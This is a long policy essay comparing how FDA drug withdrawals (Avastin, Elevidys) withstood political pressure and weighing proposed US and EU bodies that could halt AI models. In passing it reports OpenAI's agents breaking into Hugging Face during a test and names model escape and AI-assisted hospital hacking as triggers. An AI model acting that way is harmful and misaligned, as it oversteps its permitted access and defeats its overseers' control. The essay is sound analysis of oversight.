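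In 2010 a committee of outside cancer specialists voted 12 to 1 to remove breast cancer from Avastin's approved uses. The FDA's drug centre proposed the withdrawal that December. Genentech, the drug's maker, disputed the centre's reading of the data and asked for a hearing, after which the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, would decide. Pink Sheet's *US FDA commissioner's hammer falls on Avastin; breast cancer use revoked* (2011) describes the hearing as the first of its kind.

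The hearing took place on 28 and 29 June 2011. Women who credited Avastin with keeping them alive asked the agency not to take it away, and others protested outside. The committee then voted 6 to 0 for withdrawal. The FDA accepted written comments until 4 August, according to R&D World. Hamburg withdrew the approval on 18 November and explained her decision in a document that was 69 pages long, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals.

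The women's testimony raised the possibility that a drug may do little for most patients but a great deal for a few, which average results can hide. Hamburg could have kept the approval for those few if Genentech had been able to identify them, but she concluded that it had not, according to Pink Sheet's *Avastin Loses Its Breast Cancer Claim*. Women who had done well on Avastin could not know how they would have done on chemotherapy alone, and the testimony necessarily excluded women killed by the side effects. Hamburg encouraged Genentech to look for a group that benefited, and the company said it would run a new study and not appeal.

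The decision probably held partly because it was narrow. Avastin stayed on sale for certain colon, lung, kidney and brain cancers, as Hamburg noted in her statement in *FDA Revokes Breast Cancer Indication for Avastin (bevacizumab)* (2011). American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use, so a woman who was doing well on Avastin could legally continue taking it, although her insurer had more reason to refuse to pay. Genentech also kept its sales for the other cancers. In terms of the earlier illustration, V was smaller than if the drug had been withdrawn entirely.

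The president could legally have dismissed Hamburg at any time. But she could point to a condition of approval that had been public since 2008, two votes by outside specialists, and a public record in which she had answered the company's arguments. A politician who wanted to reverse her decision would have had to explain what was wrong with these grounds.

The hearing also had drawbacks. Withdrawal took eleven months from the formal proposal, and meanwhile women kept starting a treatment that the FDA's drug centre thought was not worth its risks. Patients had reason to suspect that the outcome was settled, because the same advisory committee had already voted against the drug. There was also so little evidence of benefit that the withdrawal might have held without a hearing.

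### The Elevidys halt of July 2025

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a fatal inherited disease that gradually destroys the muscles and mostly affects boys. Elevidys, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, is a single infusion of a virus carrying a gene for a shortened version of the muscle protein that patients lack. The FDA first approved it in 2023 for children aged four and five. In June 2024 a senior official, Peter Marks, overruled his staff and extended the approval to nearly all patients, although the drug had failed a large trial the year before (KFF Health News' *Despite Staff Opposition, FDA Official OKs Sarepta’s Duchenne Gene Therapy*). The approval was full for patients who could walk and accelerated for those who couldn't.

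Two boys who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after treatment, one in March 2025 and one in June. Sarepta stopped shipping the treatment for patients who could not walk. A 51-year-old then died of liver failure in a trial of another Sarepta therapy, which used the same type of virus to treat a different form of muscular dystrophy.

On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments, including those for boys who could walk. Sarepta refused, but three days later it agreed to pause shipments from the evening of 22 July, citing the importance of a good working relationship with the agency, according to Fierce Biotech's *Vinay Prasad departs FDA amid conservative criticism, controversy over Sarepta gene therapy*.

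Families wrote to the FDA and copied in their representatives. Pat Furlong, who runs the patient organisation Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy, called this an uncoordinated push in a Washington Post analysis, which News India Times republished as *What the ouster of a top FDA regulator shows*. Senator Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, raised the pause with President Trump, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and FDA Commissioner Marty Makary. Johnson argued that the families understood the risks and were willing to take them.

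Other critics attacked Vinay Prasad, the official in charge of vaccines and gene therapies, who had long been sceptical of Elevidys. Rick Santorum, a former Republican senator whose daughter has a genetic disorder, accused him of destroying Trump's legacy. The activist Laura Loomer publicised Prasad's past praise for Democratic candidates. Prasad had also made enemies over other products. The biotech company Capricor hired lobbyists for the first time in its chief executive's career after the FDA declined to approve the company's Duchenne treatment on 11 July.

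On 28 July the FDA recommended that Sarepta resume shipments for boys who could walk. Prasad left the next day. Fierce Pharma's *Vinay Prasad is back at the FDA after last month's surprise ouster* cites Politico's sources as saying that Trump had ordered his removal over Kennedy's and Makary's objections. The health department announced his return on 9 August (Cohrs Zhang, 2025, *Ousted vaccine regulator Vinay Prasad to return to FDA*). RAPS cites another Politico report, which said that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had stepped in to bring him back.

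### New evidence or pressure?

The FDA gave one new finding as its reason for the partial resumption, that the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil on 7 June was "unrelated to the gene therapy product itself". The agency had said on 25 July that it was investigating this fourth death, and it reached its conclusion three days later. Brazilian authorities thought the likelier cause was severe influenza made worse by a suppressed immune system, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta Denies Latest Patient Death is Elevidys-Linked as FDA Launches Probe*. The FDA's wording does not rule out a role for the immune-suppressing drugs that patients take with the therapy.

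This finding was relevant because Brazil had approved Elevidys only for boys who could walk. If the drug had killed one of them, the case for a complete halt would have been much stronger. But the FDA hadn't mentioned the Brazilian death when it asked for the halt, although Sarepta had reported it on 18 June (Fierce Pharma's *FDA launches probe into new Elevidys death*). Ruling out the drug as the cause therefore didn't address any reason the FDA had given. The agency announced nothing new about the three liver failures that had prompted its request (Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys*).

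The evidence of pressure is more direct here than in the Fable 5 reversal. In the same announcement, the FDA called patients "an important voice" and promised to keep responding to them. BioPharma Dive reported that Brian Skorney, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, attributed the reversal to patient advocacy and a rebuke from higher up in the administration. This was an outsider's guess, but Skorney also predicted a resignation, and Prasad left within days.

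Pressure probably explains why the FDA reversed itself so quickly. The reversal was only partial because all three people who died of liver failure had been unable to walk, and the FDA kept the hold for that group. Critics of the complete halt therefore had a reasonable case. Officials could reply that they didn't yet know whether the same virus would harm stronger boys, and that a few weeks' delay would let them find out. But they put neither argument in a document that anyone could test, and they withdrew the request as informally as they had made it.

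Prasad's removal lasted less than two weeks, but the FDA did not restore the complete halt when he came back. In November 2025 it approved a new label that limited Elevidys to patients aged four and over who can walk. The FDA had told Sarepta on 18 July that the drug should be limited to patients who can walk, so it eventually got the restriction it wanted for those at greatest known risk. The label also carries the agency's strongest type of warning, about fatal liver failure, and advises weekly liver tests for at least three months after treatment. The FDA also required Sarepta to follow about 200 patients for at least a year.

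Those limits were still in force in November 2026, when Sarepta (2026) reported quarterly Elevidys sales of $83.5 million and blamed the narrower label for lower volumes. Since April the company has been testing an extra immune-suppressing drug in about 25 patients who can't walk, hoping to make the therapy available to such patients again. It also says that boys who could walk when treated declined more slowly over three years than similar untreated boys. That would strengthen the case for the resumption, but the untreated boys were not in the same trial as the treated boys, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Makary and Prasad have left the FDA.

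### What protected each decision

In all these cases, the FDA commissioner had no for-cause protection against removal and the agency's budget depended on Congress, so neither factor can explain the different outcomes. The cases differed more in the other features of insulation and in what users still had after the decision.

| | Saccharin | Avastin | Elevidys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for acting | Any additive that causes cancer in animals | Later trials failed to confirm the benefit | Officials' judgment after three deaths |
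| Who was heard first | Public comment on a proposal; Congress held its own hearings | Company, patients and outside specialists, at a public hearing | Company, in private talks |
| What users kept | No other sugar-free sweetener | The drug, through unapproved prescribing | No other approved gene therapy for Duchenne |
| Timing of the rule | Long before the dispute | Condition attached at approval | No condition on the full approval |
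| Override | Act of Congress, with an expiry date | None used | No formal one; White House reportedly removed the official |
| Result | Ban never took effect | Withdrawal held | Halt held only for patients who can't walk |

The restriction on Elevidys lasted in the patient group where the drug's approval had been conditional, but not in the group where it had full approval. This fits the idea that a condition is easier to enforce if users know about it before they come to rely on a product. But the deaths had occurred in the conditional-approval group, so the medical evidence alone could explain the difference.

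The saccharin override was much better than the Elevidys one, even though both favoured the product's users. Congress voted in public and ordered research that could prove it wrong. If Trump did order Prasad's removal, he didn't have to say whether the reason was Elevidys, Prasad's old political opinions or something else. Other officials couldn't tell which future decisions might get them fired. Jesse Goodman, who once held Prasad's job, told the Washington Post that the FDA should balance access and safety by insulating the system from political pressure.

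### Users as witnesses and interested parties

People who object to losing a product have a personal stake in the decision, and they also know things officials need to know. Parents of boys with Duchenne could explain what a few more years of walking would mean to their sons and how much risk they would accept for it, but not how likely the drug was to destroy a boy's liver. They were also deciding on behalf of the children who would bear that risk. BioPharma Dive notes that some Duchenne patient groups receive funding from drugmakers, including Sarepta. This funding is a reason to ask about the groups' finances, but it doesn't make the parents' accounts of their sons untrue.

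A formal hearing can separate what users know from what they want. At the Avastin hearing, patients said the drug had saved them, and the FDA could then ask whether anyone could identify the women it helped. Patients who lost could at least see that Hamburg had considered their claim and why she had rejected it. The Elevidys families had no such hearing before the halt, so they took their case to politicians, who had no obligation to weigh it against the deaths. Attending a hearing also takes effort, so under Lohmann's rule turnout is better evidence than a pile of letters.

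This suggests that a procedure may withstand pressure better if it formally hears users than if it excludes them. The evidence is very few cases, and only one, Avastin, included a full hearing before the decision. That decision also had other advantages, mainly that the drug stayed on sale. Hearings can also fail, because a well-funded company can fill the room with sympathetic users and use each procedural step to delay. For an AI system that may be doing serious harm, the hearing would have to follow the suspension, as suggested earlier for cases like Fable 5.

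A hearing on shutting down an AI system would also need different witnesses from a hearing on withdrawing a drug. The people who wanted saccharin, Avastin or Elevidys were mostly asking to take a risk with their own health or their children's, whereas keeping an AI system that helps criminals break into hospitals' computers puts other people at risk. Users could describe what they would lose, but the regulator would also have to hear from the hospitals.

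## Proposed bodies for halting AI systems, and the legal limits on their independence

The FDA's decision on Avastin stood even though the president could have dismissed the commissioner at any time. The president can now dismiss most US regulators just as freely. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the protection from dismissal without cause that Congress had given members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and its reasoning applies to nearly every other federal agency. People who want a body that can halt AI systems have therefore had to look for other ways to protect it. The ruling doesn't affect the European Union, whose Commission has had the power to restrict AI models since August 2026.

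### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the FTC, because he wanted someone more sympathetic to his economic programme. The law let a president remove a commissioner only for cause, and Roosevelt didn't claim any. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the executor. The Court had held nine years earlier that a president could dismiss a postmaster at will, but it thought the FTC was different because its work was partly like a legislature's and partly like a court's. Congress then created many more commissions with the same protection.

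From 2010 the Supreme Court repeatedly refused to extend that protection to new kinds of agency. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court upheld her dismissal by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

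Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so the president must be able to remove at will anyone who uses that power on his behalf. FTC commissioners used executive power when they made binding rules, decided cases against companies, and sued in federal court. An official who could order a company to stop running a model would almost certainly be using executive power too.

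Roberts left some exceptions open. He wrote that the ruling doesn't necessarily affect the Federal Reserve, because the Fed may follow the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which no president fully controlled. Justice Clarence Thomas joined the rest of the opinion but not this part. In *Trump v. Cook*, issued the same day, the Court kept the protection for Fed governors. An AI regulator would struggle to claim the same exception because it has no comparable precedent from the early republic.

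Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented. Writing for the three, Sotomayor argued that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that Congress and presidents had been creating commissions with removal protections together since 1887. In her view, some decisions should not depend on who is "disfavored or owed a favor" by the people in office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the dissenters also asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the rule, and how closely the Fed has to resemble the early banks to keep its exemption.

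Roberts replied that independent agencies are insulated from the president but not from politics, because they become more dependent on Congress. The Lincoln Savings case gives him some support, since senators pressed its regulator. Justice Neil Gorsuch added that Humphrey seems to have got his job through loyalty to his party. These are good reasons to doubt that for-cause protection is enough, but it does have some effect, since Lisa Cook is still a Fed governor because of it.

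### What Congress can still use

The ruling doesn't change federal judges' life tenure, but judges can't begin cases. Roberts wrote that the choice to seek a court order lies "at the very core of executive authority", so Congress cannot give that choice to a federal official whom the president can't fire. Congress could also let state governments or individuals sue, although they would usually have to show that the system had harmed them or was about to.

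Congress can also write fixed criteria into the law. If a statute requires an official to act after a certain test result, the president can fire the official who acts, but the successor has the same duty. Courts can sometimes enforce such a duty, but they have much less basis to intervene when the statute only permits the official to act.

Reporting duties, such as having to publish test results and the reasons for leaving a system on, are a weaker tool. Congress might also do some of the testing itself. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Congress's auditor, GAO, is one such agency, and its head serves a 15-year term and can't be dismissed by the president. A similar office could test AI models and publish the results, but it could not order anyone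 to stop running them.

The Congressional Research Service says Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or require a supermajority, so that members from the president's party could not act alone. It warns that such rules may make it hard for an agency to act quickly, or at all. That is a serious defect in a body meant to halt AI systems. If a five-member commission needs three members to do business, a president who wants a system left on can fire three of them and not replace them. Congress could instead make a suspension start automatically when a trigger is met, and require a supermajority to lift it.

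State officials don't work for the president, so the ruling doesn't apply to them. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 15 days. But state officials face pressure too, especially where AI companies pay a lot of tax, and Congress can override state law.

### Three bills that would let the government halt a model

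Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* gives the main terms. Two competing bills were already before the House. In July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create a suspension power (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, whose terms are in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

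| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can order a halt | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks | The commerce secretary | The Homeland Security Department, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials |
| When | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | After a reported incident |
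| Who supplies the evidence | Evaluators registered with Commerce, whom the companies may pay | Independent organisations that the government licenses | The companies, which must report incidents within 15 days |

Under Anthropic's draft, the risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The harm alleged in the GPT-4o lawsuits would not count.

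The judge is the best-protected decision-maker in any of these bills. A federal judge can't be removed because of a petition or an angry senator, and the company would be able to answer the evidence in court, which Anthropic couldn't do before the June suspension. But the draft moves the pressure to the Commerce Department, because the judge can't act until the department applies. The president can fire the commerce secretary at any time, and a secretary who doesn't want to offend the president or a model's users can decide not to apply without anyone having to announce it.

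Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the draft would prohibit every other federal department, agency and officer from halting a model's development, deployment or internal use. That would protect a company from an official with a grudge. But it would also allow a dangerous model to keep running if one secretary chose not to act, much as TikTok kept running because the attorney general promised not to enforce the law.

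The trigger is less definite than it looks because it sets a minimum for the size of the harm but not for its probability. As a made-up example, if a model had a 2% chance of causing 10,000 deaths over the next year, the expected toll would be 200, four times the threshold, but a judge could reasonably find that such a disaster was neither foreseeable nor imminent. Requiring the harm to be imminent also rules out early, mild steps of the kind that bank supervisors must take when capital starts to fall. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent testing, criticized the FRONTIER Act for this and asked for ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is close.

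The court may be able to act quickly, since federal judges in other kinds of cases can issue a temporary restraining order within hours and hold the full hearing later. The steps before a case reaches the court could take much longer. Evaluators would assess a company only periodically and would have up to 72 hours after finishing to report an imminent risk. The department would then have to prepare its application.

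Critics have focused on who pays the evaluators and on how high the threshold for halting a model is. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls it a conflict of interest for AI companies to pay their evaluators. The draft bill forbids payment that depends on the result, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic told reporters that the bill follows a framework the company published earlier in the year and would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments".

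Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design. The Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's models in June without going to a judge. Under the draft, the department would have had to prove its case to a judge, and Anthropic could have presented its own test results and might well have won. That would have been a better way to settle the dispute than private negotiation, but Anthropic has still chosen the standard of proof for cases in which it expects to be the defendant.

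The FRONTIER Act would be faster, since the commerce secretary could act without going to court, and the government could seek civil or criminal penalties against a company that disobeyed. It would offer much less protection from pressure, because a president could tell the secretary to spare a popular model or to suspend one made by a company he disliked. A new under secretary would license the organisations that inspect AI companies, and the government could revoke a licence if an inspector's work proved poor. That power is sensible, but the White House could also use it to threaten inspectors who do their job well.

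The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, which is useful no matter who gives the order. A company that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day. But the bill would cover a system only if it cost more than $100 million to train and earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Unless officials treated each new version as part of an older system, a model like Claude Fable 5 would be exempt at launch and covered only after it had gained a large constituency of paying customers. The bill also leaves out incidents during structured testing, although it followed a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that began during a test with an unreleased model.

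Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would both displace state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office says in Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that safety laws for advanced models in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". This could also weaken protection from political pressure, because while state laws remain, a president who persuades the commerce secretary to wait may still have to deal with California. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would keep stricter state laws, but she had not published the bill's text by late November.

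### A new commission or a cabinet department

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, proposes a permanent agency in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). He would like it to have five members and a chair, partly because a group deliberates more and brings in more points of view. The commission could investigate companies, demand regular reports, make rules and impose fines. It could also issue emergency orders against "imminent or catastrophic threats", probably subject to court review. This trigger is broader than the ones in the House bills because a catastrophic threat would not have to be imminent.

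He thinks there is a good argument for making the commission independent, to reduce political pressure, but that Congress probably can't do so after *Slaughter*. He suggests that the president instead promise publicly not to remove members without cause. He admits that nobody could enforce the promise but thinks it "could be important".

A president's public promise not to fire commissioners would make firing one more embarrassing. But the promise would last only as long as the president wanted to keep it, which is the objection Bennett McCallum raised to delegating monetary policy. It also wouldn't bind the next president. The current president seems unlikely to make such a promise, since he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

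Sunstein leaves other features undecided. He suggests that the law might require AI companies to fund the commission. A compulsory fee would free it from yearly budget fights in Congress, and a company could not withhold payment after a decision it disliked. But a commission funded by fees from a few companies would lose income if it shut one of them down, unless the law fixed the total in advance. He would also have the commission consult the defence and state secretaries and the White House budget director in some cases. These officials have relevant knowledge, but they all work for the president, so a duty to consult them in an emergency would give the White House time to object before the commission issued an order.

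Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a more drastic plan on 3 September 2026. WLRN reports that their bill would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying "artificial superintelligence", which a summary defines to include systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Gadinis (2026) reports in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that Sanders also wants to pause AI development until a new cabinet agency is in place.

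A cabinet secretary would be the least insulated official in any of these proposals. Presidents choose their cabinets for loyalty as well as ability, and they could dismiss secretaries at will long before *Slaughter*. The plan instead protects the decision by writing it into the statute. Congress would already have banned the systems, so the secretary could not give in to upset users and allow one. That works only if people agree on which systems the ban covers. A company would argue that its model fell short of human performance in some respect, and a presidential appointee would have to decide whether the ban applied. Congress suspended the saccharin ban even though that ban had a much clearer trigger.

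A pause until the agency exists would have the unusual advantage of giving AI companies a reason to want the agency quickly, but it would also give them a reason to accept a weak one. The loss, V, would be enormous if development stayed paused for years because Congress couldn't agree on a budget or confirm a secretary.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, objects that each of these plans "ends with a federal official that works for the President". This is slightly too broad, because Anthropic's draft ends with a judge, though the case still begins with such an official.

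### An industry body modelled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American brokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. FINRA's members fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it.

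The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains how this would work for AI. Companies would submit their most advanced models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous hacking and biological abilities and for deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of offering a model in the United States. Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing. Gadinis says the Treasury's version would report to a Treasury official.

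If the body decides before a model's release, there are no public users to protest, as was the case with GPT-6.1 Astra. The staff would not be federal officials, so a president would have no formal power to fire them, and Congress would not set their budget. But the body's members would be the companies whose products it might block. They would fund it, supply much of its expertise and hire its staff when they left. They might also find it easier to agree on rules that hurt a new competitor than on rules that hurt all of them.

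In a Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compare this to credit rating before 2008, when the firms that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA tries to address the problem with a board on which public members outnumber industry members, but the three note a worry that the public members' own interests can shift over time. They mainly recommend separating three jobs from the start: writing standards, providing shared testing equipment, and evaluation. Only money from outside the AI industry would pay for writing the standards, though companies could pay for the testing equipment. This would make it harder for companies to weaken the standards by threatening to withdraw their money.

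They also argue that the body needs guaranteed access to models. Companies now grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, so an evaluator who finds something embarrassing may not be invited back. They also point out that a single test is poor evidence about a system that keeps changing. The body would therefore need the power to recall a model after release, when people would already be using it.

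A private body may be less independent of politicians than it looks. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because it found that a private organisation probably can't take such a drastic step against a company without government oversight. A private body that ordered an AI developer to withdraw its main product would face the same argument. If a government official had to confirm the order, the president could pressure that official.

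Gadinis would avoid the problem by giving the private body no power to halt AI systems. He wants an independent board to write a detailed standard for how AI companies manage safety, and outside auditors to check that each company follows it. His model is accounting, where the profession's own organisations set up an international committee in 1973 to write standards. For years the committee was, in his words, "a club", and the SEC refused to recognise its rules until it changed. In 2001 reformers separated the standard-setting body from the industry that paid for it. Its members became full-time, gave up their jobs at accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of government regulators has been able to veto appointments to the body but not its standards, which more than 140 jurisdictions now require.

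Standard-setters have unusual distance from both companies and politicians, but accounting boards have still given way under pressure. In October 2008, after European leaders demanded the change, the international board skipped its usual consultation and let banks reclassify some assets to avoid reporting losses. In March 2009, members of a US House subcommittee told the head of the American board to relax its rules on valuing assets or Congress would do it for him. The board relaxed them three weeks later. In both cases, the politicians could not fire the standard-setters but could threaten to replace their rules.

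The larger difficulty is that an audit does not itself halt an AI system. An auditor can report that a company broke the standard, and insurers, customers or a court may then react, but none of them has to act immediately. Private standards would be most useful as part of another design. For example, a law could require a model that fails a named test to be taken off the market, and a judge would then only have to decide whether it had failed.

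### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission already has the power to take AI models off the EU market. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and power chatbots. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

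The commissioners have considerable protection from political pressure. They serve for five years, and the EU treaties forbid them to take instructions from any government. A national leader can't dismiss their country's commissioner over a decision. The European Parliament can remove the Commission only as a whole, by a two-thirds vote, although the Commission's president can require an individual member to resign. The Commission's funding comes from the EU budget, which no single government controls.

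The Commission has a lot of discretion over when to act. It can require a developer to reduce a risk if its evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning one that could spread widely and affect things like public health, safety or fundamental rights. It can restrict or withdraw a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". Compared with a threshold of 50 casualties, this wording lets the Commission act earlier and on more kinds of harm, possibly including emotional dependence on a chatbot. But it also gives officials a weaker basis for refusing when a company or a government asks them to wait.

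A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, so the first warning doesn't have to come from the developer or from a politician. The Commission may then talk privately with the developer before asking it to act, and can accept binding promises instead of a withdrawal. These talks could fix a problem quickly, but they could also lead to the quiet bargaining that made the end of the Fable 5 suspension so hard to judge. A developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, whose judges the Commission can't remove.

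These arrangements protect commissioners better from an individual politician than from organised economic pressure. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission refused, but that November it proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI. Pressure from the United States would be harder to resist. Most of the leading models are American, and in August 2025 President Trump threatened new tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A commissioner who withdrew an American model might have to justify the decision to European carmakers facing a tariff, as well as to the model's users.

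The Commission's order would also apply only within the EU. The model would keep running elsewhere, and Europeans might reach it through foreign services. Withdrawal would therefore offer limited protection against dangers such as cyberattacks, which can come from anywhere.

### The testers who supply the evidence

All of these decision-makers would rely on tests run by others, so pressure on the testers could influence a decision even if the judge or commissioner making it were protected.

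In the United States, the main government testers work at a small centre in the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2026, when its researchers checked Anthropic's new safeguards, and has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

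The article gives no example of the White House changing a test result. Some people argue that a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, and it needs both. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. But an informal arrangement is worse for independence than a formal one because it leaves no record of what the White House asked for. If the centre found a serious fault in a model the president had praised, the White House could know before the commerce secretary, and outsiders might never find out.

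The centre has few defences against this. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in. The centre has also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular models performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Publishing them would offer some protection, since other researchers could notice results that looked wrong.

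FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted in June that the executive branch had created the centre without formal authorisation from Congress. A president could therefore reorganise or close it without asking legislators. The draft act, from Obernolte and Trahan, would write the centre into law and authorise $100 million a year for three years. This would make the centre harder to abolish, but a president could still choose who runs it. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* may also have put the job protection of ordinary civil servants in doubt.

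Private evaluators are less exposed to pressure from the White House than government testers are, but more exposed to pressure from the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted outside testing, but the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit what testers see and stop using them. Several groups of testers with different funders would be harder to influence than any one group. If the Commerce Department's centre, a congressional office and a foreign institute all tested the same model, anyone who wanted a reassuring result would have to persuade all three. The developer would have to give each of them access, which only a law can guarantee.

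### Prospects in the next Congress

Senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill in the autumn, but the talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In the November elections, Democrats won control of both chambers, starting in January 2027. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership, wants Congress to pass his Kill Switch Act before then, but the bill was still in committee on 26 November.

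The new majority hasn't agreed on a plan. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wants a special Senate committee on AI, but it is unclear whether the heads of existing committees would support one. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes the idea. He said he hopes the two parties can agree on "addressing catastrophic risk", which is where a shutdown power would belong.

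To pass any new limit on President Trump's influence over an AI shutdown, Congress would need either his agreement or enough votes to override his veto. He has called the idea that AI will take over the world a hoax. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. If every member votes, an override takes 67 senators and 290 House members, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.
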